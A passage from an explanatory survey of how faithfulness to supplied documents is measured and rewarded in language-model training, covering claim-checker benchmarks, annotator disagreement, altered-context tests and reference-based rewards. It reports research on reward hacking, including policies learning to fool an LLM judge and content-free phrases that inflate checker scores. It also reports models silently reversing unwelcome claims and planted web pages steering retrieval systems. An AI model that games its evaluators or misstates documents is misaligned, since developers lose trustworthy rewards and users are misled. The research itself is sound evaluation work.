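| nimble-v4-max (2026) | 79.5 | 90.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 79.5 | 87.8 | 76.5 | 60.0 |

Results vary widely around the average, depending on the dataset. On RAGTruth, the best checkers are right about nine times in ten. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, every system in the table scores about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-turbo also scored about 60% in Godbole and Jia's tests. Because such different models score about the same, the labels or the task definition may limit the scores more than the checkers' ability does.

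GauntletScore's lead on AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of summaries of full news articles, is based on 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore detected 33 of them, while one of its component models detected 21 when used alone. The interval for GauntletScore's score on this dataset is 69.8% to 83.0%.

LLM-AggreFact tests only part of a claim-based measure. It supplies the claims, most of which are single sentences, so its results do not show how well a model extracts claims from a response. That extraction step produced the repeats and non-claims that VeriScore counted as supported.

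### Different errors behind similar scores

Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to Jev and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model that cost 187 times as much to run. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. These figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's, because the claims came from the benchmark's development set, with only 45 from each dataset. The two models gave different verdicts on 15.2% of the claims. Although their balanced accuracy was similar, Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14.1%, so a model trained with Jev as its reward would start with more errors to exploit.

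Godbole and Jia found the same problem with MiniCheck and GPT-4-turbo. They split the benchmark into 14 datasets. On five of them, fewer than half of the claims that either checker flagged as unsupported were flagged by both. On ExpertQA the checkers had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse.

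Such errors also affect comparisons between systems. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points. When Godbole and Jia measured the share of unfaithful responses instead, the underestimate reached 29.8 points, because a single missed claim can make an unfaithful response look faithful. They also tested whether each measure correctly identified which pairs of systems differed significantly. On the datasets with enough systems, GPT-4-turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs and MiniCheck was wrong about 20%, but no measure ranked the worse of two clearly different systems higher.

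The errors also depended on wording. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that reused many phrases from the document. They were also more likely to reject a supported claim if it paraphrased the document heavily. Training a model with such a checker would reward it for copying phrases, even where a paraphrase was just as accurate and easier to read.

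### RAGTruth and FaithBench

*RAGTruth* (2024) is part of LLM-AggreFact and is also used as a test set on its own. It contains nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote from supplied texts, and annotators marked the exact words that the source did not support. They distinguished conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and evident errors from subtle ones. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any marked words. By that definition, hallucination rates on the question-answering part range from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. A checker could therefore score fairly well just by recognising whether a strong or weak model wrote the response, which would not help in training a single model.

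For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose difficult cases. They took summaries by ten language models, kept the articles for which five automatic detectors disagreed most often, and had people label the summaries. The best detector they tested, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. True-NLI, an entailment checker by the team that produced TRUE, scored 50.6%.

The selection of summaries explains part of these low figures. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, two or three of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%. True-NLI was one of the five, as was GPT-4o, which scored 56.3%. FaithBench shows that detectors have weak spots, but it does not measure how often they fail on ordinary summaries.

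Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, later tested newer judges on RAGTruth and FaithBench. On RAGTruth's summaries, GPT-4o scored 85.1% and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 79.4%. The best result on FaithBench was 68.8%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. This can't be compared directly with the 57.7% from 2024, because Tamber and colleagues left out the summaries with ambiguous labels.

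They then showed the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people had marked in them, and o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. The labeled summaries presumably showed it which parts of the article models tend to get wrong. Developers could use the method to compute rewards for a fixed set of training documents, but people would first have to label several responses for each document.

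### Combining several measures

Since measures make different errors, a combination might do better than any one of them. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) tested this by comparing responses with reference answers or summaries. People graded a Llama model's responses from 1 to 5, with about 100 judgments for each type of task. A second model learned from these grades how to weight word overlap, text similarity, graphs of meaning, exact matches and LLM judges. The table shows the correlations with the human grades.

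| Task | Best single measure | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.578 | 0.581 |

Only the gain on long answers is large. With 100 judgments, a correlation of 0.578 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.70, so the gains on short answers and summaries are far too small to detect. The comparison may also be uneven, because Malin and colleagues tested the combined measure on held-out responses, but their figures for single measures match those they had calculated earlier, apparently from all the graded responses.

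For single measures too, agreement with human judgement depends heavily on the task. An LLM judge that graded on a five-point scale had a correlation of 0.815 on short answers but only 0.232 on questions about a conversation. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, correlated at 0.629 on short answers and 0.235 on long ones.

GauntletScore also combines models. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0%, while the strongest of its three models scored 79.6% alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The balance of errors differed more clearly. The combination wrongly rejected fewer supported claims but also caught fewer unsupported ones, because it counts evidence against a claim only when two of its models agree. Hobbs and Hinson also describe RAIM, a 2026 method that combined ten small judges and still scored about 2.9 points below a single frontier model.

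### Where the annotators disagree

All these figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but the annotators often disagreed with each other. In TempoSum, two annotators labeled each summary, and their labels matched on 68% to 85% of the items, depending on the group of articles. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, so they knew the definitions well.

Bao and colleagues asked 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, to label summaries. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the annotators first worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 for some of the material. They then discussed their differences but were free to keep their original labels. Afterwards, alpha was 0.748 for summaries labeled either as fully consistent or as containing an unwanted hallucination.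 It was 0.58 when the calculation included a "questionable" category, for errors that some readers would not count as errors, and grouped acceptable additions with the consistent summaries.

Many of the difficult cases involve reasonable inference. In the ticket example, suppose the model tells the passenger, "Your ticket runs out on 4 June." Most people would accept this for a ticket bought on 3 June and valid for 24 hours, but a strict annotator could object that the passage doesn't say whether the 24 hours begin at purchase or at first use. FaithBench has a "benign" label for additions that are missing from the article but that readers would accept because of logic, common sense or general knowledge.

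Partial support causes a similar problem. The passage supports the time limit in the response "You can use it for 24 hours on any bus", but it does not mention buses. Whether the whole sentence fails depends on how much the extra detail matters. Hobbs and Hinson used AI agents to read a sample of GauntletScore's errors on claims from Wikipedia, and found that it often rejected a claim because of a trivial unsupported detail that the human annotators had let pass.

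A response can also leave out a qualification. "Day tickets are valid for 24 hours" omits that the rule applies only to tickets bought from 1 June. The omission is harmless for this passenger, but the sentence is too broad as a statement about day tickets in general. In their study, do Rosario and Atef told their models to reject a claim if any "materially important" part was missing or overstated. Careful readers can still disagree about which parts are important.

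Disagreement among annotators limits how well a test can evaluate any measure. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are supported and 100 are not, and that the annotators wrongly mark 5% of the supported claims as unsupported. The "unsupported" group then contains 145 claims, 45 of which are actually supported. A perfect checker would pass those 45, so it would appear to catch only 69% of the unsupported claims, and its balanced accuracy would be 84.5%. A checker that made the same mistakes as the annotators would score higher. When the leading systems are within a point of each other, nobody can tell from the ranking whether the top system judges support better or reproduces the labels' mistakes more closely.

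Researchers often avoid the problem by removing the uncertain cases. Malin and colleagues let assessors skip responses they were unsure about. Tamber and colleagues excluded 151 of FaithBench's 750 summaries because people had labeled them benign or questionable. They also tested the excluded summaries with the judge that had reached 84.0%, and it rejected 34 of the 84 benign ones and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. In training, each of these borderline responses would have received a reward value, and the agreement figures don't measure whether that value would have been right.

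### Agreement before and after training

The test sets described here contain responses from models that were not trained to score well on the measure under test, so they may contain few or no examples of errors that such training would make common. An error that occurs once in 1,000 responses has a 61% chance of being absent from a labeled set of 500, and a single occurrence would hardly change the balanced accuracy.

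Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked a judge's errors step by step through training, using grade-school math problems rather than faithfulness. Wang trained two small models with GRPO, using rewards from an LLM judge that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The strongest judge had an AUC of 0.873 on solutions the larger model wrote before training, which is good by the standards of most agreement studies. The judge accepted 22% of wrong solutions at the start and 54% later in training, while the larger model's accuracy on new problems stayed at about 61%. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the lack of progress came from the judge.

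Over 12 combinations of judge and model, judges with a higher AUC before training still tended to end up accepting fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide uncertainty range of −0.94 to −0.14. Two judges with almost the same AUC, about 0.70, differed in how quickly they came to accept wrong answers. The model needed about 30 training steps to halve the share of wrong answers that one judge still rejected, and about 45 steps with the other.

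Wang's models were small, the training had no KL penalty, and the judges had no reference to check against. A faithfulness checker that can consult the document may be harder to exploit. But Godbole and Jia's checkers missed about half of the unsupported claims that stayed close to the document's wording, and a model might exploit that weakness. A reward for support encourages such wording, so training could increase the share of responses on which the checker is least reliable.

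A study of agreement can therefore show that a measure is too poor to use, or help developers choose a threshold for responses like the labeled ones, but it cannot show that the measure's scores will still match human judgement after a model has been trained on them. To check this, developers need people to label new responses at several points during training, including pairs of responses to the same prompt that the measure scores differently.

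## Controlled tests with altered contexts and altered responses

Agreement with human labels shows how often a measure is right on a given collection of responses, but not what affects its scores. To find that out, researchers change one thing about the response, keep the rest fixed and check whether the score changes as it should. For example, if they reword response A without changing its meaning, its faithfulness score should stay the same. They can test the model that answers in a similar way by editing the context. If they change the ticket passage to say 36 hours instead of 24 and ask the same question, a model that uses the passage should now answer 36.

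### Missing, conflicting and false contexts

FaithEval, the source of the magnetic wood example, contains 4,900 questions with altered contexts. For about 2,400 of them, Ming and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the evidence for the answer, so the right response is "unknown". Another 1,500 pair the original document with an altered one that supports a different answer, and the right response is "conflict". For the remaining 1,000, school science questions, GPT-4o invented evidence for a wrong option, and the right response is that option. Ming and colleagues prompt the model to use only the information in the context, and in the first two groups they also explain when to answer "unknown" or "conflict", respectively.

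Ming and colleagues tested 18 models, all from September 2024 or earlier. The table gives results for seven of them. The figures for false contexts are those listed in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025).

| Accuracy (%) | Answer missing | Documents conflict | Context false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.0 | 94.4 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.9 | 93.2 | 47.5 |
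| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.1 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.6 | 85.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 37.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 14.4 | 57.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.4 | 2.6 | 75.7 |

Phi-3-mini, the smallest of these models, followed false contexts most often but hardly ever reported that two documents disagreed. A model that repeats whatever the passage says will do well on false contexts, so a high score there is weak evidence of careful reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did fairly well on all three tasks, which shows that a model can follow false contexts and still report conflicts between documents.

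GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without any context. With the false contexts, its answers matched the context only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample of the same task, so the contexts were not hard to understand. The model seems to have relied on what it already knew, despite the instruction to use only the context.

Some of the differences come from the scoring, which looks for keywords. On questions whose answer was missing from the context, Phi-3-medium scored 7.4% when only the exact word "unknown" counted as correct and 25.3% when other phrases also counted. But the longer list of accepted phrases includes "not", so a wrong answer containing "not" would also pass.

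Ming and colleagues also tested the "conflict" instruction, which tells models to watch for conflicts, on normal contexts that contained none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. A reward for reporting conflicts could also lower accuracy on normal contexts if the training prompts included too few of them.

### Replacing a fact in the passage

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, ConFiQA, by replacing facts that models were likely to know. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4 write a short description containing each fact. They then replaced the key name throughout with another of the same type, such as one country with another. A third of ConFiQA's 18,000 questions are about a single replaced fact. The rest need several steps to answer, half with one fact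 replaced and half with every fact replaced.

The test reports two rates and a ratio:

- P_c is the share of responses that give the passage's answer, without negating it or also giving the original one.
- P_o is the share that give the original answer.
- The reluctance ratio is M_R = P_o / (P_c + P_o).

On questions about a single fact, GPT-4o had a P_c of 12.1% and a P_o of 56.7%, so its M_R was 82.5%. The older and much smaller Llama-2-7B had a P_c of 61.5% and an M_R of 29.4%. M_R leaves out responses that match neither answer, which were almost a third of GPT-4o's responses. It also penalizes some good responses. A response that gives the passage's answer but also mentions the usual answer counts toward P_o, because it contains the original answer.

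Automatic replacement can also produce a passage that contradicts itself. One published example changes the Indian film *Gully Boy* into an American one and asks for the currency of its country of origin. The altered passage still calls it a Hindi-language film and contains the phrase "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the software replaced the word "in" as if it were an abbreviation of India. A model that answers "Indian rupee" may be relying on its memory or on the rest of the passage.

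The wording of the question also made a large difference. When Bi and colleagues presented the passage as something Bob had said and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", Qwen2-7B's P_c on single facts rose from 24.0% to 58.0%. Part of the apparent reluctance may therefore come from ambiguity, since a question about a film's currency could reasonably refer to the real film. But the new wording didn't help every model, and Llama-3-8B's P_c fell from 35.8% to 32.7%.

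### Training on replaced facts

Bi and colleagues built a training method, Context-DPO, from the same data. Each training pair has a response that follows the altered passage, marked as better, and one that follows the original facts, marked as worse. Both responses come from sentence templates, so the method needs no human labels or checker. The table shows the results on questions about a single replaced fact.

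| Model | P_c before (%) | P_c after (%) | M_R before (%) | M_R after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 92.3 | 29.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 69.7 | 55.3 | 15.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 78.6 | 50.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 74.3 | 65.4 | 13.5 |

The improvements of 35% to 280% in the paper's summary are relative increases in P_c, averaged over the three parts of the test. In percentage points, the average gain was about 18 for Llama-2-7B and 45 for Qwen2-7B. Much of the 280% comes from the questions with every fact replaced, where Qwen2-7B rose from only 10.0% to 54.9%.

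The models also improved on Natural Questions, a separate dataset with replaced answers, where they gave the passage's answer 93.6% of the time on average. But the "Bob" prompt alone had already raised their scores to between 78% and 87%, so training added only 5 to 11 points. Bi and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses, on the faithful responses alone. This raised Qwen2-7B's P_c on single facts by less than one point. They conclude that the model needs the contrast with the worse response. That may be right, but the small effect could also mean that the fine-tuning was too light for a fair comparison.

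To check for damage, Bi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without any context. The four models' main scores changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points, so the models kept most of their factual knowledge. This doesn't show whether the models could still recognize a bad document. In every training pair, the passage was false and the better response repeated it, so no example taught the models when to doubt a passage. Bi and colleagues also say they have not extensively tested the method in ordinary RAG, where most retrieved documents are accurate.

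### Newer models and unwelcome claims

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their main claim, which models would accept in one version and reject in the other. Both versions present the claim as the finding of a large study. The models summarized each document, and an LLM judge decided whether the summary reported the claim as written. The faithfulness gap is the rate at which summaries did so for acceptable claims minus the rate for unacceptable ones.

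Every model summarized the acceptable claims faithfully more often than the others, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarizing about 99% of the acceptable claims and 66.7% of the others. Within the Llama-3.1 family, the gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Models rarely altered claims on subjective questions, where they presumably had no firm answer of their own. The pattern across models resembles the FaithEval and ConFiQA results, in which stronger models often followed the context less.

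The failures differ in how much harm they do. On unsafe or socially sensitive claims, Claude refused to write the summary in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. Tulu-3-70B, an open model, reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases after DPO training on general preferences, up from 6.2% before. Users can see that something is missing when a model refuses, but a reversed claim leads them to believe the opposite of what the document says. The overall rate counts both as unfaithful, so using it as a training reward would give a model no incentive to refuse rather than reverse the claim.

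Artificial documents may have made reversals look more common than they are. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 real posts containing health misinformation. With a direct prompt, between 37% and 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but most of these only softened the claim. Across all 4,592 responses, including those where the models reasoned first, the researchers found 2 reversals.

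They also examined where the gap comes from. Removing safety examples from both SFT and DPO reduced a small model's overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, although its faithfulness on safety topics improved by 7.5 points. Rebuilding the DPO pairs so that the better response in each was the faithful summary of an unwelcome document reduced the gap more, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. As in Context-DPO, the choice of which response to mark as better changed the model's behavior considerably.

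### When the context is wrong

FaithEval's false contexts and ConFiQA give higher scores to responses that follow a false passage and are therefore factually wrong. A better score means that the model defers more to the documents it is given. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the documents come from and what the user wants.

The main argument for following the context is that the user or company often has information the model lacks. A transport company's own files are a better guide to its tickets than what the model learned in training, and the company's rules may have changed since. A fact in ConFiQA has changed in this way. One passage replaces Joe Biden as the US head of state, and the test counts "Joe Biden" as the original fact. He left office in January 2025, so a model that answers from its training instead of the passage would now be wrong too. A model can't reliably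 tell an invented name from recent news using the prompt alone.

A user may also want to know what a document says, whether or not it is true. For example, Zahraei and colleagues say that software that extracts information from clinical notes should record the symptoms a patient reports, even if they conflict with medical knowledge. If a summary corrects a document without saying so, the reader can't judge the document.

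The argument against always following the context is that documents contain errors, and some people write them to mislead. A RAG system that searches the web may fetch a satirical article or a page planted for chatbots to repeat. A model trained to always follow its context would pass these claims on, and anyone able to place a page in the search results could change its answers. The harm is greatest when people act on the response. Zahraei and colleagues accept that a model should intervene when a user asks "should I drink bleach?", whatever the retrieved page recommends.

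The two sides disagree less when the model can report the claim while openly doubting it. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary with a separate disclaimer as faithful, but ConFiQA's rules would usually count a response that adds the original answer as a failure. When Zahraei and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness by instructing the model not to add any knowledge, opinion or judgment, Gemma-3-12B's faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26.3 points, largely because it had been relying on disclaimers. A reward that penalizes every unsupported sentence would also discourage disclaimers, since the document doesn't support them.

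### What a true response settles, and its cost

A true response written for each prompt removes the ambiguity. Suppose the company's file wrongly says that day tickets last 48 hours, when they last 24. If the passenger asks what the company's website says, the true response is "48 hours". If the passenger asks how long the ticket lasts, it is "24 hours", perhaps with a note that the website is out of date. A measure that compares responses with the passage gives "48 hours" full marks in both cases, while one that compares them with the true response can reward the correct answer to each question.

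A company can also set a policy through the true responses it writes. One company might want its chatbot to follow internal files even when they look odd, and another might want it to report the discrepancy. A model trained on a company's true responses would learn that company's rule, whereas a score for support from the context doesn't account for the company's choice.

The disadvantage is the labor involved. An annotator can judge whether a passage supports an answer from the passage alone, but to write the true response they must also know whether the passage is correct. Even checking existing material takes a lot of work. Three people reviewed each of the 3,900 FaithEval questions with missing or conflicting answers, which makes at least 11,700 reviews. For the false contexts, Ming and colleagues mostly relied on software that looked for the words of the intended answer. The exact answer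 phrase appeared in only 68.9% of those contexts, although the models' accuracy dropped just as sharply on that subset.

True responses also go out of date, as the Joe Biden example shows. Developers could reduce the cost by asking a model each question with and without the passage and paying experts only where the two answers differ. This would miss errors that appear both in the passage and in the model's answer without it.

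### Adding phrases without content

The tests with altered responses keep the document fixed and check whether the measure reacts only to changes in factual content. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six measures of whether a document supports a summary. QuestEval generates and answers questions, and SummaC-Conv uses entailment. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for evaluation. ChatGPT-DA prompts an LLM judge, here GPT-4o-mini, for a score.

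To find phrases that might raise the scores, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each measure. Two of these pairs were "the document" and "document discusses". They then tested the sentence fragment "the document discusses" and a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. Neither contains any information about the document's content.

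On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points. For many of these measures, the increase was larger than the score difference between summaries by stronger models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. ChatGPT-DA scores hardly changed.

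In one example the researchers chose because it was striking, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has "structural memory". Adding "The document discusses" after the claim raised the score to 0.49. A threshold of 0.5 would still reject the longer version, but a reward based on the score itself would strongly favor it. Measures that first extract claims might be safer, since the added phrase contains no claim, but VeriScore's non-claims show that extraction can fail too.

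### What shallow features predict

Ramprasad and Wallace also tested whether measures rely on surface features. They trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from six of them:

- the overlap in word pairs between summary and document
- the share of the summary's names that also occur in the document
- the similarity of their sentences in meaning, as a language model represents it
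- the share of new words
- the share of new sentences
- how much shorter the summary is

A summary was easy if the network classified it correctly with high confidence, and hard if the network was confidently wrong.

All six measures had their highest AUC on easy summaries and a lower one on hard summaries, with QuestEval and SummaC-Conv falling the most. This suggests that much of the measures' agreement with people comes from cues such as copied wording, which a model can learn to produce without becoming more accurate. The hard group may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because labeling errors are probably concentrated there. If an annotator mislabeled a summary, the network's correct prediction would look like a confident mistake.

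### Real corrections and harmless edits

A useful measure's score should change more when an error is corrected than when only the wording changes. Ramprasad and Wallace compared the two using summaries in which people had fixed the errors with minimal changes. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the summaries in ways that should not affect accuracy, such as paraphrasing, reordering or using synonyms. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after the human corrections. Scores on most of the other measures rose substantially when GPT-4 added an irrelevant sentence from the document and left the error in place, often by as much as when the error was fixed.

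Averaging explains part of that increase, since each added claim that the document supports reduces the weight of the false one. It is harder to justify that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to summaries reworded with negations. For example, one summary said that the author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the rewrite said that the author did not realize it was not on that day.

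*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) later found the same weakness with long documents. The study applied seven harmless edits to summaries of science fiction stories, European human rights judgments and computer science papers, and tested six measures, four of which Ramprasad and Wallace had also used. Most of the measures can't process a long document at once, so the researchers compared each summary sentence with the most similar passages in the document, kept the sentence's highest score and averaged these scores across the summary.

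None of the measures was stable under every edit. UniEval failed on equivalent negations in all three collections. Scores from MiniCheck, tested here in a newer, larger version, changed very little overall, but it still had trouble with negations, especially in the legal texts. AlignScore dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened a legal summary. Using these scores as rewards would discourage accurate paraphrases of legal text, and a model could learn to keep the original wording even where a simpler version would help readers.

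A language model made the edits in both studies and may sometimes have changed the meaning, especially when it added a negation. Mujahid and colleagues checked their edits with an entailment model, but such models may also handle negation poorly. Some of the drops in score may therefore be correct, because the edit changed the meaning. Bad edits can't explain the effect of the fixed phrases, which add no facts to the summary.

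### An LLM judge with knowledge of its own

ChatGPT-DA resisted the added phrases and separated real corrections from harmless edits better than the other measures. But like the question-answering models in FaithEval, it sometimes favored real-world facts over the document it was given. Ramprasad and Wallace tested it on Wikipedia facts and altered versions of them, each with a document that supported it. ChatGPT-DA scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the document was accurate, and in 3.1% when the document was false and the unsupported summary was true.

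The rate is still low, and the judge's training data probably covered the altered facts well. But these errors rank two summaries of the same document in the wrong order, which matters in GRPO. They would also be concentrated on the prompts where developers most need an accurate score, such as those about a rule that changed after the judge's training ended. A judge and a model with similar training data are likely to share the same outdated facts. The judge would then score the model's response as faithful and reward it for ignoring a correct document.

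## Training experiments that reward closeness to the true response

Developers who have a true response for every training prompt can either train the model to imitate it, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or let the model write its own responses and reward those that come close to it. SFT is simpler and takes less compute, so the reward is only worth using if it produces a better model than SFT does on the same data. One objection to the reward is that the true response is usually only one of many right responses to a question.

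### Early work and a blended reward

Researchers first used overlap scores as rewards mainly in machine translation. According to *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), those attempts often led to unstable training and worse output.

*Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations* (2023) used PPO to train T5-base, a small model, for conversations based on a supplied text. The reward was a weighted combination of BLEU, which compared the model's response with the true response, and BERTScore, which compared the model's response with the supplied text. BERTScore matches words by how similarly a language model represents them, so a synonym can earn partial credit.

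To set the weight, the researchers had two OpenAI models each answer 25 prompts from each dataset and asked an expert which answer in each pair was better. They tried different weights and kept the one whose reward agreed best with the expert. The best weight was 0.04 for one dataset and 0.92 for the other, and the correlations with the expert's choices were 0.23 and 0.29. With 25 comparisons per dataset, correlations that low could be due to chance.

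The gains depended on the supplied text. In MultiDoc2Dial, the texts are fairly long and contain much that is irrelevant to the question. There the reward raised BLEU from 25.4 after SFT to 31.2, and overlap with the supplied text hardly changed. In FaithDial, the texts contain little except the answer. The model learned to copy them, so word F1 with the supplied text rose from 75.5 to 94.7, while BLEU fell from 13.7 to 12.8. In one conversation about accounting, the true response was one short sentence, but the trained model returned nearly the whole passage. The paper's overall score, the sum of four overlap measures, still rose from 223.9 to 243.2.

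The researchers also tried a reward from a classifier they had trained to tell true responses from the SFT model's responses. The classifier was right 96% of the time on FaithDial's test set, but the model trained with this reward had the lowest overall score.

### BLEU as a reward for general instructions

Chang and colleagues returned to BLEU with stronger models and GRPO. They first checked how often the response people prefer gets the higher BLEU score, using about 900 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models. They scored each response against references written by other language models.

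BLEU agreed with the users in 60.9% of pairs when a very small model wrote the single reference for each prompt, and in just over 72% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o wrote it. Agreement increased with more references and reached 74.2% with five. Always choosing the longer response agreed with the users in 65.1% of pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences agreed in 76.7%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the small gain from using five references instead of one good one is uncertain.

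This seems to conflict with the ticket example, where BLEU strongly favored the false answer, but the two responses in an Arena pair usually differ in much more than one number. For example, one prompt asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, and the preferred response matched the reference in both its language headings and the figure of 6.1 billion. BLEU did poorly on math and reasoning prompts, probably because people can write the same result in many ways.

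Chang and colleagues used the BLEU score of the response against the reference as the training reward. They drew 50,000 prompts from an existing collection, mostly writing tasks, and trained on the 5,000 for which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU. People wrote 45.2% of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest. They report no check of the references' accuracy, so some may not be true responses in the strict sense. The table shows average scores on four tests of instruction following, which GPT-4.1-mini graded.

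| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, brief SFT) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as using a reward model, whose scores take far longer to compute. But it did not clearly beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the references. When Chang and colleagues gave SFT as many training steps as GRPO, SFT did better than GRPO with BLEU on both Qwen models and about the same on Llama. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the references, whether the model learns from them by imitation or through a reward.

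Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of responses, one from the BLEU-trained model and one from the model trained with a reward model, without knowing which was which. One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the other model's response in the remaining 47.5%.

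### Effects on factual claims

The same study offers some of the most direct evidence on whether closeness to a reference makes responses more factual. Chang and colleagues used VeriScore on three sets of 100 to 200 questions each. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Score (%) | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, precision | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| FreshQA, F1@K | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
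| LongFact, precision | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| LongFact, F1@K | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians, precision | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| AskHistorians, F1@K | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest precision on all three sets. Its lead over SFT was 6.7 points on FreshQA but only 1 point on AskHistorians, which is too little to mean much with 100 questions. The SFT model was apparently trained for a single pass through the data, so the table doesn't show how the BLEU-trained model compares with the stronger SFT model.

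VeriScore also doesn't test whether a response answers the question. One FreshQA question asks for the age of the world's oldest living person. The BLEU-trained model said this was Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022. It gave a wrong birth date and never stated her age, but added that she had lived through both world wars and seen many technological advances. VeriScore accepted at least 13 of the response's 19 claims, including the false claim that Tanaka was the oldest living person.

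### The probability of the true response

Instead of comparing two texts, a reward can measure how probable the model finds the true response. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, have the model reason about a question and write an answer. They then remove the answer, put the reference answer in its place and read off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. The reward is

mean probability of the reference tokens after the reasoning − the same mean without the reasoning

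with negative results set to 0. The reward therefore measures how much the reasoning helped. It doesn't depend on the answer that the model wrote, so if sound reasoning ends in a wrong answer, the whole response still earns the reward.

An alternative is to multiply the probabilities, which gives the probability of the complete reference answer. Yu and colleagues found this too sensitive to single words. Suppose the reference for the ticket question is "valid for 24 hours", each word is one token, and the model is more likely to write "good" than "valid". In three sampled responses, the probability of "valid" is 0.01 or 0.05, regardless of whether the reasoning is right. The probability of "24" is 0.9 if the reasoning is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. The words "for" and "hours" each have a probability of 0.9.

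| Reasoning leads to | Probability of "valid" | Product | Mean | Log of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.05 | 0.0365 | 0.69 | −3.3 |
| 24 hours | 0.01 | 0.0073 | 0.68 | −4.9 |
| 48 hours | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.47 | −7.8 |

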